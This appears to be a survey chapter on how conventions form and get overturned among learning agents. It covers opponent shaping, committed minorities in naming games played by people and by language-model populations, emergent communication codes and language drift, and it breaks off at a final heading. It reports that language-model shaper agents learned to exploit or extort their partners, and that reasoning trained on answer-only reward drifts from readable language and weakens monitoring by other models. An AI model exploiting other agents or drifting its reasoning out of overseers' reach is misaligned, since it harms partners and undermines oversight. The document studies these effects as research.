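A designer who can modify only one member of a team can try to steer the rest through it. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Pre-Strategy Intervention, which gives the chosen agent an extra reward for following a desired convention, on top of the team's reward. An added network module combines the agent's observations with a measure of how well it is following the convention, and feeds the result into its value estimates. The other agents receive only the team's reward and adapt to the chosen agent. The chosen agent keeps learning the task, unlike an agent that never adapts.

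Liu and colleagues tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with many possible conventions for giving hints, and used a human convention called "5 Save" as the target. Teams with the intervention followed the convention consistently, while ordinary teams mostly didn't. The extra reward without the added module also established the convention, but those teams played the game less well. Applying the method to every agent did not improve play and often made teams follow the convention less. The researchers suggest that it is hard to give several agents extra goals that don't conflict.

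These results come from only five seeds per condition. The theory behind them guarantees only that some intervention on an agent won't lower the chance of the desired outcome, and doing nothing also meets that standard. The designer must also know which agents' decisions depend on which others. One agent would have much less influence in a large population matched at random. Among 100 hunters, for example, converting one changes the share who hunt stag by one percentage point.

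### Can shaping serve exploitation?

A learner that can steer its partners towards a better equilibrium may also be able to steer them towards one that benefits only itself. Zhou and colleagues' tournament in the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this depends on the method. These are the average payoffs when each type of learner met an ordinary one:

| Learner | Its own payoff | Ordinary learner's payoff |
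|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

LOLA took the larger share but left its partner better off than another ordinary learner would have. M-FOS, a 2022 method that trains over many complete training runs of its opponent, kept nearly all the gains. But it has to reset its opponent many times, which a real opponent would rarely allow. M-FOS gained little against a Reciprocator, at −0.98 to −1.06.

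Language models can also influence other learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. One agent in each pair, the partner, updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour changed its partner's.

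In a stag hunt, nine of ten ordinary pairs settled on hare. With a shaper, all the runs settled on stag, and both players got about 3.96. Only five runs had a shaper, but if shaping had no effect, a split this extreme would occur about once in 500 experiments. A hare hunter got 3 against a stag hunter and 1 against another hare hunter, which puts the threshold at 1/2, so this was an easier case than the running example.

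In the prisoner's dilemma, the same method gave the shaper 3.96 and its partner 0.10, though the partner could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. In chicken, where each player does better if the other swerves, pairs without a shaper sometimes ended at one player's preferred equilibrium and sometimes at the other's. Pairs with a shaper always ended at the shaper's preferred equilibrium, with payoffs of about 3 to 1. Shaping is benign in the stag hunt because both players prefer the same equilibrium. When players prefer different outcomes, the evidence so far suggests that a shaper gets the one it prefers if its partner doesn't shape.

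If two learners can each shape how the other learns, they may move from exploitation to cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models that adapt to a partner during a single 100-round prisoner's dilemma. A new agent trained against one of these models learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted. But when two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

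They then trained learners from the start, with half of each learner's games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. These learners ended up cooperating. Learners ended up defecting if they played only other learners or were told in advance whom they were facing, because neither group needed to work out how to adapt to its partner.

This defence works only when each learner can shape the other. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents with more computing power could exploit those with simpler learning rules, and the language-model results support this concern. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper needed only repeated play with a partner that kept learning from it, without access to the partner's weights or training.

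## Committed agents and critical mass

The learners in the previous section all adapted to their partners, even while steering them, but a committed agent keeps to one action whatever the others do. It may be a program with a fixed strategy, a stubborn person, or someone paid to act that way. According to critical mass theory, a convention that looks stable can collapse once enough committed agents oppose it, even if they have no more wealth or authority than anyone else. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that must be committed for this to happen.

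If every uncommitted hunter in the stag hunt knew what share of the population hunts stag, the threshold would determine the critical mass. More than 75% of the population would have to be committed to stag to overturn hare, and more than 25% committed to hare to overturn stag. Most models and experiments find a much smaller critical mass, because people and programs rarely know the true shares and respond instead to a few recent encounters.

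### The naming game

Researchers usually study critical mass with the naming game, in which agents try to agree on what to call something. Each agent keeps a list of the names it knows. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, used a version with only two names, A and B. Each step goes as follows:

1. A randomly chosen agent speaks to another.
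2. The speaker picks a name at random from its own list and says it.
3. If the listener knows that name, both of them delete any other name from their lists.
4. If the listener doesn't know it, the listener adds it.

When an agent with only B on its list hears A, it adds A to the list. If it then hears A again, it drops B, but if it hears B, it drops A. A committed agent always says A and never changes its list.

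Xie and colleagues started with everyone on B except the agents committed to A. In a very large population where anyone can meet anyone, the critical mass is 9.79%. With 5% committed, their equations give a steady state in which 89% of the population still knows only B, and fewer than 1% have switched to A. As the committed share rises towards 9.79%, the share that knows only B falls gradually to 65%. Just above 9.79%, B disappears entirely because the steady state has merged with the threshold and both have vanished, as happened with the stag equilibrium when exploration rose too far.

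In a finite population, random fluctuations will eventually convert everyone even if the committed group is below the critical mass, but the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Above the critical mass, it grows only logarithmically.

### Why a few agents are enough

Let D be the share of agents that know only A, including the committed ones, minus the share that know only B. Let c be the committed share, b the share that know only B, and m the share that know both. Subtracting one of Xie and colleagues' equations from the other gives

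dD/dt = mD + c(b + m/2).

The first term favours whichever name is ahead, because agents that know both names hear the leading one more often and forget the other. The second term is the push from the committed agents, which always favours A, however far behind A is. When B is the convention, the two terms oppose each other, and the committed agents succeed if their push stays larger than the first term until D reaches zero.

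The same equation shows why founding a convention takes fewer committed agents than overturning one. If the population is evenly divided, D is zero and only the push remains, so any committed share tips a large population to A. In a small group, chance matters too, and a few committed agents only improve A's odds. Once B is established, tipping a large population to A takes a committed share of almost 10%.

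Once D has passed zero, the committed agents can become ordinary agents and the first term will still keep A growing. If they do so earlier, B recovers.

### From one person in 327 to 40%

Small changes to the rules move the critical mass. It falls to about 7% if only the listener updates its list, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review by Andrea Baronchelli, gives a range of 10% to 40% for versions in which agents vary in how committed they are.

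The critical mass of committed agents can also be far smaller. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, let agents talk in groups as well as pairs. If every listener already knows the speaker's name, the group agrees on it with probability β, and its members drop all other names. Otherwise they keep the names they have, and listeners who didn't know the speaker's name add it. The researchers ran this model on face-to-face contacts recorded by wearable sensors among 327 people at a French high school. With β at 0.336, a single committed agent, 0.3% of the population, converted everyone in 95% of runs. With β at 1, one committed agent failed to convert the population.

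Most of the effect comes from β, which measures how readily agents give up a name, rather than from groups, as the paper's title suggests. Suppose nearly everyone knows only B, and agents talk in pairs. If each agent speaks once per unit of time on average, an agent that knows both names teaches A to others at a rate of 0.5 and forgets it, by hearing or saying B, at a rate of 1.5β. At β = 1, agents forget A three times as fast as they pass it on, so it never spreads far from the committed agents. At β = 1/3, the two rates are equal. Slightly above 1/3, agents forget A only a little faster than they pass it on, so even a single committed agent can make A build up until it takes over. Below 1/3, A spreads without committed agents, but agents are so reluctant to drop either name that both survive. Agents that give up names less readily are therefore easier to convert, as long as β stays above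 1/3.

When Iacopini and colleagues increased the group size from two to five, the committed minority prevailed across a narrower range of β, but in much larger groups the range widened again. A large group is less likely to contain only people who know the new name, but when it does agree on that name, many members convert at once.

### Fixed agents among Q-learners

Agents in the naming game get no rewards, but in *Destabilising Conventions using Temporary Interventions*, Marchant, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) tested committed agents in populations that learn from payoffs. They simulated 1,000 Q-learners on a network, each interacting only with its neighbours. Pairs chose among ten actions and were rewarded for matching and penalised for mismatching. After 5,000 steps, when one action had become the convention, they replaced some of its followers with agents that always chose the second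 most popular action.

In earlier experiments, the same group placed such agents in the population from the start, before any convention existed. Agents with many neighbours, or with well-connected neighbours, sped up agreement much more than agents at random positions. Marchant and colleagues found the same when they used fixed agents to overturn an established convention, so they put these agents in the positions with the most neighbours.

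The number needed depended on the network:

| Network | Fixed agents needed to replace the convention | Time they had to stay | Fixed agents used to dissolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few agents have very many neighbours) | 40 | 1,000 steps | 100 |
| Small-world (tight clusters with a few long links) | 40 | 1,500 steps | 200 |
| Random | about 100 | not tested | not tested |

With too few fixed agents, the old convention lost some followers near them and then stabilised. When 40 fixed agents in the scale-free network left after 500 steps, the old convention quickly recovered, though a small group kept the new one permanently. When they instead left after 1,000 steps, the new convention had already overtaken the old one and stayed ahead, though it was less firmly established than when the agents remained. Clusters in the small-world network were slow to change but also less likely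 to change back.

To dissolve a convention without choosing its successor, the experimenters had each fixed agent pick one of the seven least popular actions. This took more fixed agents than promoting a single action, because their influence was divided. An unpredictable new convention then formed. It reached several hundred more agents when the fixed agents left after 2,000 steps than when they stayed, because those that stayed kept obstructing it.

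A large group needs fewer agent-steps in total (the number of agents times the steps each remains) than a small one, because doubling the number of agents cuts the time needed by more than half. The bonuses in the stag hunt followed the same pattern. The saving shrinks as the group grows. If only the number of agents matters, and not how long they stay, the smallest group that works is best.

All ten actions gave the same reward, so these populations had no stake in which one they chose. Each learner also explored a quarter of the time, which probably made the conventions easier to dislodge. A later thesis, *Convention Emergence and Destabilisation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Marchant, 2017), extended the work to networks whose links change over time and to planners who can see only part of the network.

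### An experiment with people

Observers of women's progress in company leadership had suggested critical masses of 30% or even 40%, but they could not vary the size of the minority to check. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) varied it in a laboratory version of the naming game.

They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, players in random pairs typed a name for the face without knowing the other's answer. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Afterwards, players saw only their partner's answer. Players didn't know how large the group was.

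Each group soon settled on a name. Confederates of the experimenters then all switched to a different one and used it until the end. The experimenters ran five pairs of groups. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other.

| | Confederates below 25% | Confederates at 25% to 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 5 |
| Groups in which most other players adopted the new name | 0 | 5 |
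| Other players using the new name at the end | 6% on average | 72% to 100% |

In the groups that fell short, players who tried the new name went back to the old one. In one of the five pairs, the group that failed and the group that succeeded differed by a single confederate.

Centola and colleagues had chosen 25% in advance, from a model in which players use whichever name they have heard most often recently. A memory of about 12 rounds fitted people's behaviour best and predicted 80% of their choices. The tipping point can be calculated by assuming that each player uses the more common of the last 12 names they heard and tosses a coin if there is a tie. If 25% of the group is committed, about 3% of the others will use the new name because they happened to meet many committed players. This raises the new name's share to nearly 28%, which leads about 5% of the others to use it, and so on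 until everyone does. With 20% committed, the process stops when fewer than 2% of the others use the new name. The tipping point is 24.2%, the same as in Centola and colleagues' simulations of large populations.

The critical mass therefore depends on memory. In their model, it is a little over 10% if players remember four rounds and 40% if they remember 100. This probably explains why people were harder to convert than agents in the simplest naming game, who can change sides after hearing the new name twice.

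The experiment is good evidence that a tipping point exists, because every group above the threshold switched and none below it did. It is weaker evidence that the threshold is exactly 25%, because one player made up 3% to 5% of a group and no group had a minority between 21% and 25%. Trials lasted about 45 rounds on average, so they can't show whether a smaller minority would have succeeded eventually. The confederates also stayed to the end, so it is unclear whether the new name would have lasted without them. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to hold for every convention.

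### Language models that start without a preference

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with language models as players. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all released in 2023 or 2024, usually in groups of 24 copies of the same model. The prompt told each agent to pick one letter from a randomly ordered list of ten, and that it would gain 100 points for matching its partner and lose 50 for failing to. The prompt also listed the agent's last five encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

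All four models reached a shared convention, three of them within about 15 rounds. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose any of the 26 letters.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even when the agents had no initial preference. To see why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, consistent with a fair coin. After one encounter, agents nearly always kept a letter that had succeeded and switched from one that had failed, and overall they still chose the two letters equally often.

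The difference appears after two encounters. An agent that plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, has failed once with each letter. It chooses M next 85% of the time. In the reverse case, where it plays Q and meets M, then plays M and meets Q, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. Across the most likely histories, M's share at the third encounter is 56%. Agents that meet M more often then succeed with it more often, which reinforces its lead.

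A test of single agents with empty memories would therefore have missed the bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant also developed a bias, so the bias doesn't come from that fine-tuning. The bias is clearer for some pairs of letters than for others. In the paper's 2024 preprint, groups of Llama 3 agents chose M over Q and X over Y in all 40 runs for each pair, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

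### How many committed models it takes

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in which every agent remembered only successes with one letter, and added agents committed to the other. The letter that usually won from a fresh start, which they call the strong convention, was harder to overturn than the weak one. Critical masses ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2, a majority of the group. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weak convention drifted to the strong one without any committed agents.

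The comparison between models isn't exact, because Llama 3 played in larger groups, with a memory of three encounters instead of five and a different time limit. The other models had 30 rounds to switch. The gap between strong and weak conventions is more informative. It means that the critical mass depends on the population and on which convention is replacing which, so a test in one direction may be a poor guide to the other.

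A finding by Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, supports this. They took their data from an earlier study, by Flint and three of the same colleagues, of how often four models choose each of two words after every possible history of up to five encounters. They then simulated thousands of agents that follow those probabilities. This makes large populations affordable. They used eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", and simulated 10,000 agents when measuring the critical mass. These are the medians when they placed committed agents at random:

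| Model | Strong convention, anyone can meet | Strong convention, four fixed neighbours each | Weak convention, anyone can meet | Weak convention, four fixed neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

The medians leave out 15 cases, all with Llama, in which the established convention collapsed without any opposition. At the other extreme, in seven cases the convention survived until every agent was committed to the alternative.

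### Networks and memory

The table also shows that conventions are usually easier to overturn when agents keep meeting the same few neighbours, though Llama is an exception. An experiment in which any agent can meet any other may therefore overstate how robust a population would be in use.

The position of committed agents matters even more. Passaro and colleagues also used a network in which a few agents, the hubs, have many more neighbours than the rest. The median critical mass was 3% of the population when the committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were at random positions, and 35% when they were at the positions with the fewest neighbours. This order held in every case they tested and agrees with the earlier results for Q-learners, so someone who wants to protect a convention should watch the hubs first.

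Changing the network reversed which convention usually formed in only two of 42 combinations of model and word pair. In one, GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, "she" became the convention in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" became the convention in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. The reversal became stronger as the population grew, so it isn't a chance effect of small populations.

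A network can also prevent agreement altogether. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, June 2026) reports 432 runs with groups of 16 agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every agent had three neighbours, but the experimenters arranged the links in eight ways. Four of the networks mixed the agents well. In the other four, which the paper calls centralized, agents were clustered or further apart. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters.

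| Network | Encounters before settling, memory of 2 | Encounters before settling, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Well mixed | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered | 926 | 190 |

Longer memory made well-mixed groups settle more slowly and clustered groups settle faster. A group counted as settled once its number of conventions stopped falling, even if several remained. Clustered groups with a long memory settled quickly because each cluster fixed on its own letter and kept it. Longer memory left more conventions in both kinds of network, and clustered networks always kept more than well-mixed ones.

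Agents that linked different clusters matched their partners least often because their neighbours disagreed and a long memory preserved the conflicting evidence. For most of each run, the agents' choices were closest to fictitious play, a rule in which a player assumes that partners will act as they have recently and picks the best reply. Centola and colleagues' model of people works in much the same way.

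Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied only how conventions form, without committed agents. Their results suggest that in a clustered network with long memories, a planner might have to win over each cluster separately. Passaro and colleagues kept memory fixed at five encounters, so nobody has measured how memory and network shape together affect the critical mass among language models.

Baronchelli co-authored the experiment with people, both studies that measured critical mass in language models, and the study of group conversations. The results agree well with one another, but the studies use the same game and share many assumptions. The results would be more convincing if other groups repeated the studies with different tasks.

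### When people have a stake in the old convention

In all these experiments, the new convention was worth as much as the old one. Players who switched to another name for a face lost nothing beyond a few failed rounds. The word pairs in Passaro and colleagues' simulations carry social meaning, but the agents still earned the same for agreeing on either word. Many real conventions differ because people may have invested in the old one, like the typists who had learned QWERTY, or may be attached to it.

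Centola and colleagues modeled this by letting players value a match on the old name more than a match on the new one. They report that committed minorities could still win and needed to be only slightly larger. That may be true for a weak preference, but the calculation with a memory of 12 suggests that the critical mass rises from 24% to about 43% if a match on the old name is worth twice as much.

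The stag hunt adds a further difference, because hare is safe and stag isn't. Suppose uncommitted hunters remember what their last 12 partners hunted, choose the animal that would have earned more against them, and toss a coin if there is a tie. The same calculation then gives:

| Change | Critical mass if hunters know the true shares | Critical mass if they remember 12 partners |
|---|---|---|
| From hare to stag | 75% | 53% |
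| From stag to hare | 25% | 4.4% |

A short memory makes both conventions easier to overturn, but it weakens the stag convention far more. A hunter gives up stag after meeting four hare hunters in 12 rounds, which happens fairly often by chance even when hare hunters are rare. A hunter gives up hare only after meeting at least nine stag hunters in 12 rounds. If 5% of a large stag-hunting population were committed hare hunters, they would eventually end the stag convention.

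Committed agents also give up some of their payoff. When 53% of the population hunts stag and the rest hunt hare, each committed stag hunter earns about 2.1 a round, though it could get 3 from hare. This doesn't change how programs with fixed strategies play, and the confederates in the experiment weren't playing for the prize money. Volunteers would bear the loss until the others joined them, and each would do better by leaving the job to someone else. A planner could pay each volunteer 0.9 a round to make up the difference, and stop once enough of the others had switched.

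## Languages that agents invent

In the naming game, agents only have to agree on a name for one thing. A language must also give different things different names, so agents can fail even when they agree. The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case of this problem in his 1969 book *Convention*.

In his signalling game, a sender sees whether the world is in state 1 or state 2, which are equally likely, and sends signal A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses act 1 or act 2. Each gets a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise.

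The sender has four fixed strategies. Two are separating, meaning they use a different signal for each state, and two are pooling, meaning they send the same signal in both. The receiver also has four, which makes 16 combinations. Two always succeed, one in which A means 1 and B means 2, and one in which the meanings are swapped. Two always fail because the receiver reads the sender's code backwards, and the other 12 succeed half the time. The two perfect codes are the game's conventions, and the payoffs favour neither, as with the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

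### From a lucky success to a code

*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a common model of how players learn this game, based on urns like David's. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one urn for each signal. Each urn starts with one ball per option. In this model, the players add a matching ball only after a success.

Suppose that in state 1 the sender draws A and the receiver draws act 1, both by chance. After this success, the sender uses A in state 1 with probability 2/3, and the receiver answers A with act 1 with probability 2/3. In state 2, the sender still picks either signal equally often, but A now succeeds only 1/3 of the time, while B still succeeds 1/2 of the time. The next success in state 2 therefore has a 60% chance of involving B, so one chance success has made both halves of the same code more likely. In 2009 Argiento,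 Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that such learners end up at one of the two perfect codes with probability 1.

With two meanings and two signals, two pairs that learn separately have an even chance of ending at opposite codes. If a sender from one pair then meets a receiver from the other, they either always succeed or always fail, so the average success rate is 50%, no better than guessing. With ten meanings and ten signals, there are about 3.6 million perfect codes. A sender and receiver with randomly chosen codes understand each other 10% of the time on average, and there is a 37% chance that they do not agree on what any signal means.

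More complex games have the same problem. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example from the card game Hanabi, in which agents that train together may learn that a hint about blue cards means "play your leftmost card". A new partner would take the hint to be about blue cards.

### Codes that merge meanings

With three states, three signals and three acts, learners can get stuck at an imperfect code. For example, the sender might use A for states 1 and 2, and B or C for state 3. The receiver answers A with act 1 or act 2 at random, and answers B and C with act 3. They succeed 2/3 of the time, and neither can do better by changing alone. If the sender tried B in state 2, the receiver would wrongly choose act 3. If the receiver answered B with act 2, it would fail, because the sender uses B only in state 3.

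In partial pooling, agents use the same signal for more than one state. Simon Huttegger showed in 2007 that the replicator equation leads to this outcome from a whole region of starting points, so it isn't a rare accident. Capone (2026) notes in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* that reinforcement learners also reach such equilibria with positive probability.

Capone's own experiments show merging on a larger scale. One neural network, the speaker, receives worked examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid and sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. A second network, the listener, must apply the rule to a new grid from those symbols alone. There are about a trillion possible messages, but a speaker that learned only from the listener's success used around 50 of them for 239 families of rules. One could identify the family from the message only 9%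 of the time. Doubling the length of the messages didn't help, so a shortage of possible messages wasn't the cause. When the listener's errors also adjusted the speaker directly, one could identify the family 42% of the time.

### Rewards for speaking and listening

In the worst case, the sender's signals carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it can be surprisingly stable. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time in Lewis's game, so a receiver who always chooses act 1 succeeds 90% of the time. The sender at first uses signal B half the time in both states, then starts to use it more often in state 2 and equally less often in state 1. The receiver gains nothing from listening until the sender uses B more than 90% of the time in state 2 and less than 10% of the time in state 1. Until then, the sender gains nothing from the change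 either.

Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) tried to get learners past this stage in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their speaker received an extra training signal based on

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x),

where m is the message, x is what the speaker has seen, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The quantity is high when the speaker uses many different messages overall but its choice depends closely on what it sees. The listener received a similar signal for acting differently when it had a message than it would have without one.

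In one test, each agent saw a handwritten digit and the listener had to give the sum of the digits. In another, one agent could find treasure but not reach it, and its partner could reach it but not see it from a distance. Eccles and colleagues ran each version 50 times and counted the runs in which the agents clearly did better than they could have without communicating.

| Extra training signal | Successful runs, digit sums | Successful runs, treasure hunt |
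|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| For speaking | 98% | 84% |
| For listening | 88% | 64% |
| For both | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener's actions, a method from earlier work, produced no successful runs with the digits. A speaker can influence its listener with messages unrelated to what it sees.

These signals make the agents likely to find a code, but they don't determine which one or ensure that it is good. In a typical treasure hunt, the first agent learned to report only whether the treasure was in the rightmost of four tunnels, so its messages didn't distinguish between the other three.

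Capone found that the order of training can have the same effect. When the speaker trained on one-, two- and three-step rules together from the start, it soon sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, and its partner solved only 2.3% of new three-step rules. When the speaker trained on one-step rules first, its partner solved 15.8%. With one-step rules, a constant message does noticeably worse than an informative one, so the speaker never settles on it. Adding Eccles and colleagues' speaking signal to the mixed training worked about as well, at 15.0%.

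The speaking signal may be the more dependable of the two. In a small pilot with two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the code collapsed in all four runs with mixed training and all four with staged training. With the speaking signal, seven of the eight saved versions that Capone evaluated had an informative code, though they solved only 6% to 8% of new rules. With another set of rules, the code didn't collapse under either order, and Capone couldn't find a way to predict which sets would cause collapse.

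### Language models that write their code down

Language models can also develop a code without any change to their weights. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) paired models from two developers, GLM-5 as sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. The sender had to describe a four-letter string using twelve binary symbols, and the receiver had to pick that string out of eight. From time to time a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each agent's instructions after reading that agent's results.

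The pair succeeded 90.6% of the time on strings that had not appeared in training. A receiver with no code that only matched patterns of repeated letters would have succeeded 58.9% of the time. The code was written in plain text in both agents' instructions, so anyone could read it. However, the same model rewrote both sets of instructions, and its tendencies may have helped the agents converge.

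A harder game had 216 strings and 256 possible messages, too few messages to give each letter its own block of symbols. The pair succeeded 11.2% of the time. The sender often used one message for several strings, and the receiver's memory of 19 rounds held about one successful example on average, but the receiver usually needed three to work out the code. When Anand and colleagues told the receiver the sender's rule, it succeeded 96.8% of the time.

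They then penalised the sender for reusing messages, kept successes in the receiver's memory longest, and improved the sender's instructions before the receiver's. The sender settled on a nearly unambiguous code in four of seven attempts, and some pairs then communicated successfully.

### Human examples first, then practice

To help people understand the agents' code, designers can teach the agents some human language and let them learn the rest through self-play, in which they practise with each other for reward. In *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested which should come first. They used two games, one about objects with six properties and one in which a listener uses an English description to pick a photograph out of ten. In both, agents did best when they saw all the human examples before any self-play.

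Suppose a language has ten words for ten meanings, and human examples cover four of them. If agents learn those four first, self-play has to find distinct meanings for the other six words. If self-play comes first, the agents invent a complete code, and the examples then correct only four words. On average, 2.4 of the other six words already have one of the four corrected meanings, so the language has duplicate words and 2.4 meanings have no word. Lowe and colleagues saw this kind of damage in a version with ten words.

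In the photograph game, agents that had one round of teaching followed by self-play did much worse with English than agents that alternated between the two. The alternating agents' English usually got worse during each block of self-play, then recovered and improved during the next block of teaching. Freezing the speaker during some of the training helped slightly.

### Why a taught language drifts

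Language drift is the gradual loss of a taught language under task reward. It can happen despite the lock-in described earlier because a language usually has more signals than it needs, so an agent can change some of them on its own without being misunderstood.

In Lewis's game, a spare signal allows the meaning of another signal to reverse without a single failure. Suppose A means state 1, B means state 2, and C is unused. The receiver may come to read C as state 1, which causes no errors because nobody sends it. The sender can then switch from A to C in state 1. Now nobody sends A, so the receiver may come to read it as state 2, and the sender can start using it in that state. Only an outsider who still speaks the original language would notice the change. With only two signals, the same reversal would have required both players to change at once or to fail for a while.

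A language model that reasons in writing before it answers is likewise both the writer and the reader of that reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that nothing limits how far the reasoning can move from human language when training rewards only the final answer. There is a limit when a model learns to imitate fixed examples.

Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using either reward or examples, with five runs of each method per model. To measure drift, they had other models read part of the reasoning and guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve fewer than one problem in ten before training, reasoning learned from reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples. For Qwen, which could already solve about 61%, there was almost no difference. They conclude that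 drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour, though this rests on one dataset and a comparison of three models.

Llama and Gemma runs trained on reward were also worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than runs trained on examples. Within each family, the runs had started from the same model and trained on the same problems, yet they diverged, like separately trained pairs in Lewis's game. A model may therefore be a poor monitor of another model's reasoning even when both started from the same model.

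Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach. This result is weaker than it sounds because their measure of drift includes the model's answers, not only its reasoning. A model that reasoned in perfect English but never made the mistakes people make would count as having drifted infinitely far. More direct evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

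*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes the usual remedies for language drift, which keep the model close to its original behaviour, for example by penalising departures from it or freezing some of its layers. Another option is to let the language change but check that agents still understand it the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a method that tests agents on shared events, restricts them to terms they use consistently, and renegotiates terms that have drifted. The method cut disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models.

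### Re-teaching and newcomers

Designers can also make agents pass their language on to new learners, which is called iterated learning. A newcomer sees only some of the language, so whatever it can't work out from those examples is lost. In Lowe and colleagues' object game, which has a million possible objects, a code with an arbitrary name for each object would not survive. A code with a word for each of the 60 property values could, because ten well-chosen objects display all of those values.

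Two methods from 2020 train networks on messages produced by other networks. In Yi Ren and colleagues' neural iterated learning, new networks briefly imitate the previous generation, play the game for reward, and then produce examples for the next generation. The resulting languages were more systematic. Yuchen Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning starts with a model trained on human language. One copy practises for reward, and a second copy, which hasn't drifted from human language, learns from the first copy's messages and replaces it. In a translation game, this reduced drift and improved task performance.

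Ease of learning can also favour a language with too few words to keep meanings apart. Capone reanalysed an experiment by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which people learned an invented language for 27 meanings, with each person learning from the previous person's output. Within ten generations, between two and five distinct words were left. When the experimenters removed words with several meanings from what each person learned, about 16 were left. Re-teaching therefore works best alongside some pressure to give different meanings different words.

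Making a population larger is less reliable. Mathieu Rita and colleagues found in 2022 that larger groups of neural agents developed more stable and structured languages only if the agents learned at different speeds. The outcome also depends on how agents meet. In Lewis's game, large populations that mix at random settle on one of the two codes. But *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022) finds that when agents choose their partners, stable groups can form in which some agents send in the first code and understand the second, while the rest do the reverse, so each type can talk only to the other.

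A population can help even if its members never interact. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents separately on the same human examples, then trained a single student to imitate them all. The student did better with English than an agent trained alone, and a majority vote among the 50 did better still.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

All these methods help a group reach or keep a shared code, whereas other-play trains agents not to rely on any choice that a stranger might make differently. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers earns a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9.

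Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1. They score perfectly with their training partner but fail with agents from other runs, which have settled on different levers. Other-play randomly relabels these nine levers for each agent during training, so the agents can't settle on one of them. Choosing among the nine then pays 1/9 on average, so the agents learn to choose the lever that pays 0.9. They would choose it even if it paid only 0.12, because that is still more than 1/9.

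Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than use it too. But other-play can only remove choices between interchangeable options. It would make no difference in the running stag hunt example, because swapping the labels of stag and hare changes the payoffs. In Lewis's game, it would leave the players guessing, since every code depends on an arbitrary choice. The designer also has to know which options are interchangeable, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that this is computationally hard to work out.

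### Language models as strangers

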